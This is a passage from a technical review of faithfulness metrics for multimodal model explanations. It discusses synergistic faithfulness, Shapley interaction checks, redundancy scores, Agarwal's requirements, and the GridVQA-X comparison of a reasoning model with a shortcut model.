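| Note only | Reversed | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |

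Synergistic faithfulness works when the model needs both inputs. When either input is enough, it scores the correct maps lower than the reversed ones. Image deletion does better in this case because it scores the two equally. With many patches and words, synergistic faithfulness approaches −1, its lowest possible value, for the correct maps and 0 for the reversed ones. When the model uses only the note, every pair of maps scores 0 because the image and note don't interact.

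Ky and colleagues reduce this problem by choosing datasets designed to discourage answering from the text alone. Individual questions may still be redundant, and an average over a dataset would hide them.

Joint deletion ranks the correct maps first in all three cases, but it can fail to detect a bad map. If the model needs both inputs, removing the right word lowers its confidence even if the image map is wrong. Joint insertion detects this error because confidence rises only when both pieces of evidence are visible. When either input is enough, insertion can miss a bad map because one good map is enough to raise confidence. Deletion then detects the error, since confidence falls only when both pieces of evidence are removed. The two tests are therefore most useful together, as in *Tracing the Evidence*.

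### Checking the score against Shapley interactions

Ky and colleagues checked their score against the Shapley interaction index, which averages the interaction between two parts over different choices of what else is visible. Calculating the index exactly is impossible with about 2,000 patches and words, so they reduced the number of combinations to 256 by sorting the patches and words into eight groups: the highlighted patches, the highlighted words, and six groups that each mix some of the remaining patches and words.

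The rank correlation between the score and this baseline was 0.92 over 200 examples. The score took 11 seconds per example, and the baseline took 281.

Part of this correlation comes from how the two measures are defined, since they share terms and use the same highlighted groups. The index gives a weight of one seventh to each possible number of visible bundles, from none to six, and synergistic faithfulness is the average of the first and last of these seven cases. The result still shows that the extreme cases are a good guide to those in between. But the correlation was 0.90 even for random maps, so it isn't evidence that better explanations get higher scores.

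### Small differences between methods

The table gives each method's average over the three models, with the standard deviation across examples in the last column.

| Method | CVBench | MMStar | RePOPE | Overall | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.099 | 0.128 | 0.095 | 0.102 | 0.13 |
| Rollout | 0.103 | 0.133 | 0.090 | 0.101 | 0.14 |
| Gradient × Rollout | 0.110 | 0.137 | 0.081 | 0.099 | 0.13 |
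| Input × Gradient | 0.092 | 0.112 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.12 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.084 | 0.109 | 0.085 | 0.089 | 0.12 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.075 | 0.103 | 0.083 | 0.084 | 0.11 |
| TAM | 0.082 | 0.114 | 0.070 | 0.081 | 0.11 |
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.074 | 0.102 | 0.079 | 0.081 | 0.11 |
| Random | 0.069 | 0.096 | 0.068 | 0.073 | 0.10 |

AttnLRP, which passes relevance backwards through a transformer using special rules for its attention layers, ranked first. Its lead over random maps was only 0.029, less than a quarter of its standard deviation. The lead is statistically reliable because the benchmark uses every example in the three datasets, but it barely helps predict which method will do better on a particular picture.

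The choice of model affected the score more than the choice of method. On MMStar, random maps scored 0.172 with InternVL, while the best method scored 0.079 with Qwen2.5-VL and 0.072 with LLaVA-1.5. This is expected, because the score's end point is the model's own interaction. Dividing the score by that interaction, where it is clearly positive, would make results easier to compare across models.

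TAM and LLaVA-CAM did little better than random maps, although both were designed for models that combine images and text. Ky and colleagues suggest that these methods highlight prominent objects even when the model's reasoning doesn't depend on them. For a question about how many scarves were in a picture, both methods highlighted a bright red mat and a person's torso.

The implementation may also have affected how the methods ranked. Ky and colleagues adapted most of the methods themselves and left out a recommended noise-reducing step of AttnLRP because it caused numerical errors. The score also depends on the text map, so a method with a good image map can lose points for ranking the words badly.

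### When redundancy is useful

A high synergy score is the wrong aim if the image and the text each give the model good reason for its answer. For example, a diagnosis that the X-ray and the note support independently is safer than one that fails when either is missing. In *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers*, Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026) treat such backup evidence as something an explanation should show.

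A negative interaction doesn't identify backup evidence by itself. *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* (2025) reads a negative value as redundancy, but *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) points out that one feature may instead have switched the other off. Kim and colleagues therefore add a second measure, the redundancy gap score. Let g(both) be the rise in the model's output when a patch and a word are both visible, and m the larger of the rises they produce alone. For a single choice of background, the score is

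R = max(0, min(g(both), m)) / (1 + |g(both) − m|)

R is high when one part alone does about as well as the pair. These three invented cases show why R has to be reported with the interaction.

| Case | Patch alone | Word alone | Both | Interaction | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.50 |
| The word cancels the patch | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.07 |
| The word is irrelevant | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |

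The interaction can't separate the first two cases, and R can't separate the first from the third. Together they distinguish all three.

Interactions also don't indicate whether an answer is right. In one example from *MultiSHAP*, a model correctly answered "No" to "Are both dogs white?" although its negative interactions outweighed the positive ones by 46.64 to 32.74. In another, the model called a white bottle top orange although positive interactions made up 62% of the total. Those positive interactions included links to irrelevant objects in a refrigerator.

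### Agarwal's requirements

Agarwal proposed three requirements for multimodal explanations in 2025. The first, modality influence, compares the model's output before and after a neutral stand-in replaces one input. If the output changes by Δf and the explanation of that input changes by ΔE, then

ΔE ≥ αΔf − β

for fixed constants α > 0 and β ≥ 0. A model that depends on the X-ray must therefore have an X-ray heatmap that changes when the X-ray is gone. Agarwal also wants the reverse, so that a model that ignores the X-ray gives a heatmap that doesn't change. The inequality doesn't require this. If Δf is 0, it asks only that ΔE be at least −β, which is always true, and a vivid heatmap over the lungs passes. An upper limit on ΔE would catch that case but would reject a correct heatmap when either input is enough.

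Agarwal calls the second requirement synergistic faithfulness. Ky and colleagues later gave the same name to their score, which is different. Agarwal's version changes only one input and leaves the others intact. Keeping only the highlighted parts of that input should leave the output almost unchanged, and removing only those parts should change it a lot. In the pneumonia example where either input is enough, every image map passes the first check and fails the second.

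The third requirement, unified stability, limits how far a map may move after a harmless change to its own input or a small change to the other one. If both limits hold near the original input, they also cover changes to image and text at once:

change in image map ≤ L₁ × (change in image) + L₂ × (change in text)

If L₁ = 2 and L₂ = 1, an image change of 0.05 and a text change of 0.1 may move the image map by at most 0.2. In an example from Agarwal, a captioning model gave the same caption, about a white dog next to a bicycle, before and after a tiny change to the photograph. The explanation, which listed concepts instead of regions, ranked "memes" above "puppy" and "labrador" after the change.

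Stability depends on what counts as a small change. Replacing "left" with "right" changes one word but can reverse the answer. When it does, the heatmap should move if the model processes the question correctly.

### GridVQA-X: a reasoning model and a shortcut model

Agarwal also called for artificial tasks in which researchers know what each input contributes, and co-authored one, *GridVQA-X* (Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues, 2026). It uses images of coloured shapes on a grid, paired with questions such as "How many red squares are left of the blue circle?" The correct explanation consists of the red squares to the left (the targets) and the blue circle (the anchor). Harder questions have two or three anchors.

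Two MDETR models were trained, each on a different set of images. In the first set, extra red squares lie in the wrong places, so counting every red square gives the right answer only 36% of the time. The second set has no such extra squares, so counting every red square always gives the right answer.

The first model answered almost every question about the first set correctly. The second answered every question about its own images correctly, but only 49% of those about the first set. On sparse grids, it correctly answered only 8% of counting questions with two anchors and both colours and shapes, but all the questions that asked only about objects of one colour and shape, such as "Is there any red circle?"

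Belsare and colleagues then tested whether explanation methods could distinguish the models, and concluded that none could. For three methods that produce heatmaps, they measured the share of heat on the correct objects, averaged over all question types and both grid densities.

| Method | Reasoning model | Shortcut model |
|---|---|---|
| DIME | 27.9% | 27.2% |
| MultiSHAP | 56.0% | 64.2% |
| MultiViz | 44.0% | 41.8% |

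DIME separates the effects of each input from their interaction, and MultiViz here uses gradients. The results of both methods hardly differ between the models. MultiSHAP's maps fit the correct objects better for the shortcut model, and Belsare and colleagues conclude that MultiSHAP favours shortcuts. Their summary gives higher figures for MultiSHAP, 61.6% and 68.9%, with a similar gap.

The comparison is flawed because each model is tested on its own images. The shortcut images contain no red squares in the wrong places, so they have fewer irrelevant objects that could receive heat by mistake. MultiSHAP could score higher there for that reason alone. The shortcut model also uses the targets, because they are the only red squares in its images. Only the heat on the anchor should differ between the models, but the measure combines targets and anchors. A fairer test would give both models the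 same images from the first set and compare the heat on the misplaced squares.

MultiSHAP also highlighted misplaced squares for the reasoning model. Belsare and colleagues treat this as an error, because removing those squares doesn't change the correct answer. But MultiSHAP hides random parts of the input, and when the blue circle or the word "left" is hidden, even the reasoning model may count every red square. Some of this highlighting may therefore be faithful.

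### Interaction scores and reasoning steps

Two other methods give one number for the whole interaction between image and text. EMAP compares the model with the best approximation that adds separate image and text effects, and InterSHAP uses Shapley values, as in the study of brain-tumour patients. EMAP attributed about 60% of the shortcut model's predictive power to interaction. This large interaction is correct, because the model needs the question to determine what to count and the picture to count the red squares. Belsare and colleagues nevertheless call it a false finding of synergy. The size of the interaction can't show whether the model used the word "left".

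They also expected the interaction to grow with the number of anchors for the reasoning model. Instead, on counting questions that used both colour and shape, the interaction measured by EMAP fell from 0.821 with one anchor to 0.673 with three, and that measured by InterSHAP fell from 0.921 to 0.629. This is weak evidence against the methods, since interaction measures how much the output depends on the two inputs together, which need not rise with the number of reasoning steps. Extra anchors also restrict where the targets can be, which may lower the interaction by making the answer more predictable. With three anchors on a sparse grid, "1" was the answer to 37.2% of counting questions.

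Belsare and colleagues acknowledge that simple shapes on a grid lack the noise and complexity of real tasks, but the two models allow a sharper test than the one in the table, which scores only the image explanations. On an image from the first set, changing "left" to "right" should usually change the reasoning model's count but not the shortcut model's. A faithful text map should therefore give "left" substantial weight for the reasoning model and almost none for the shortcut model.
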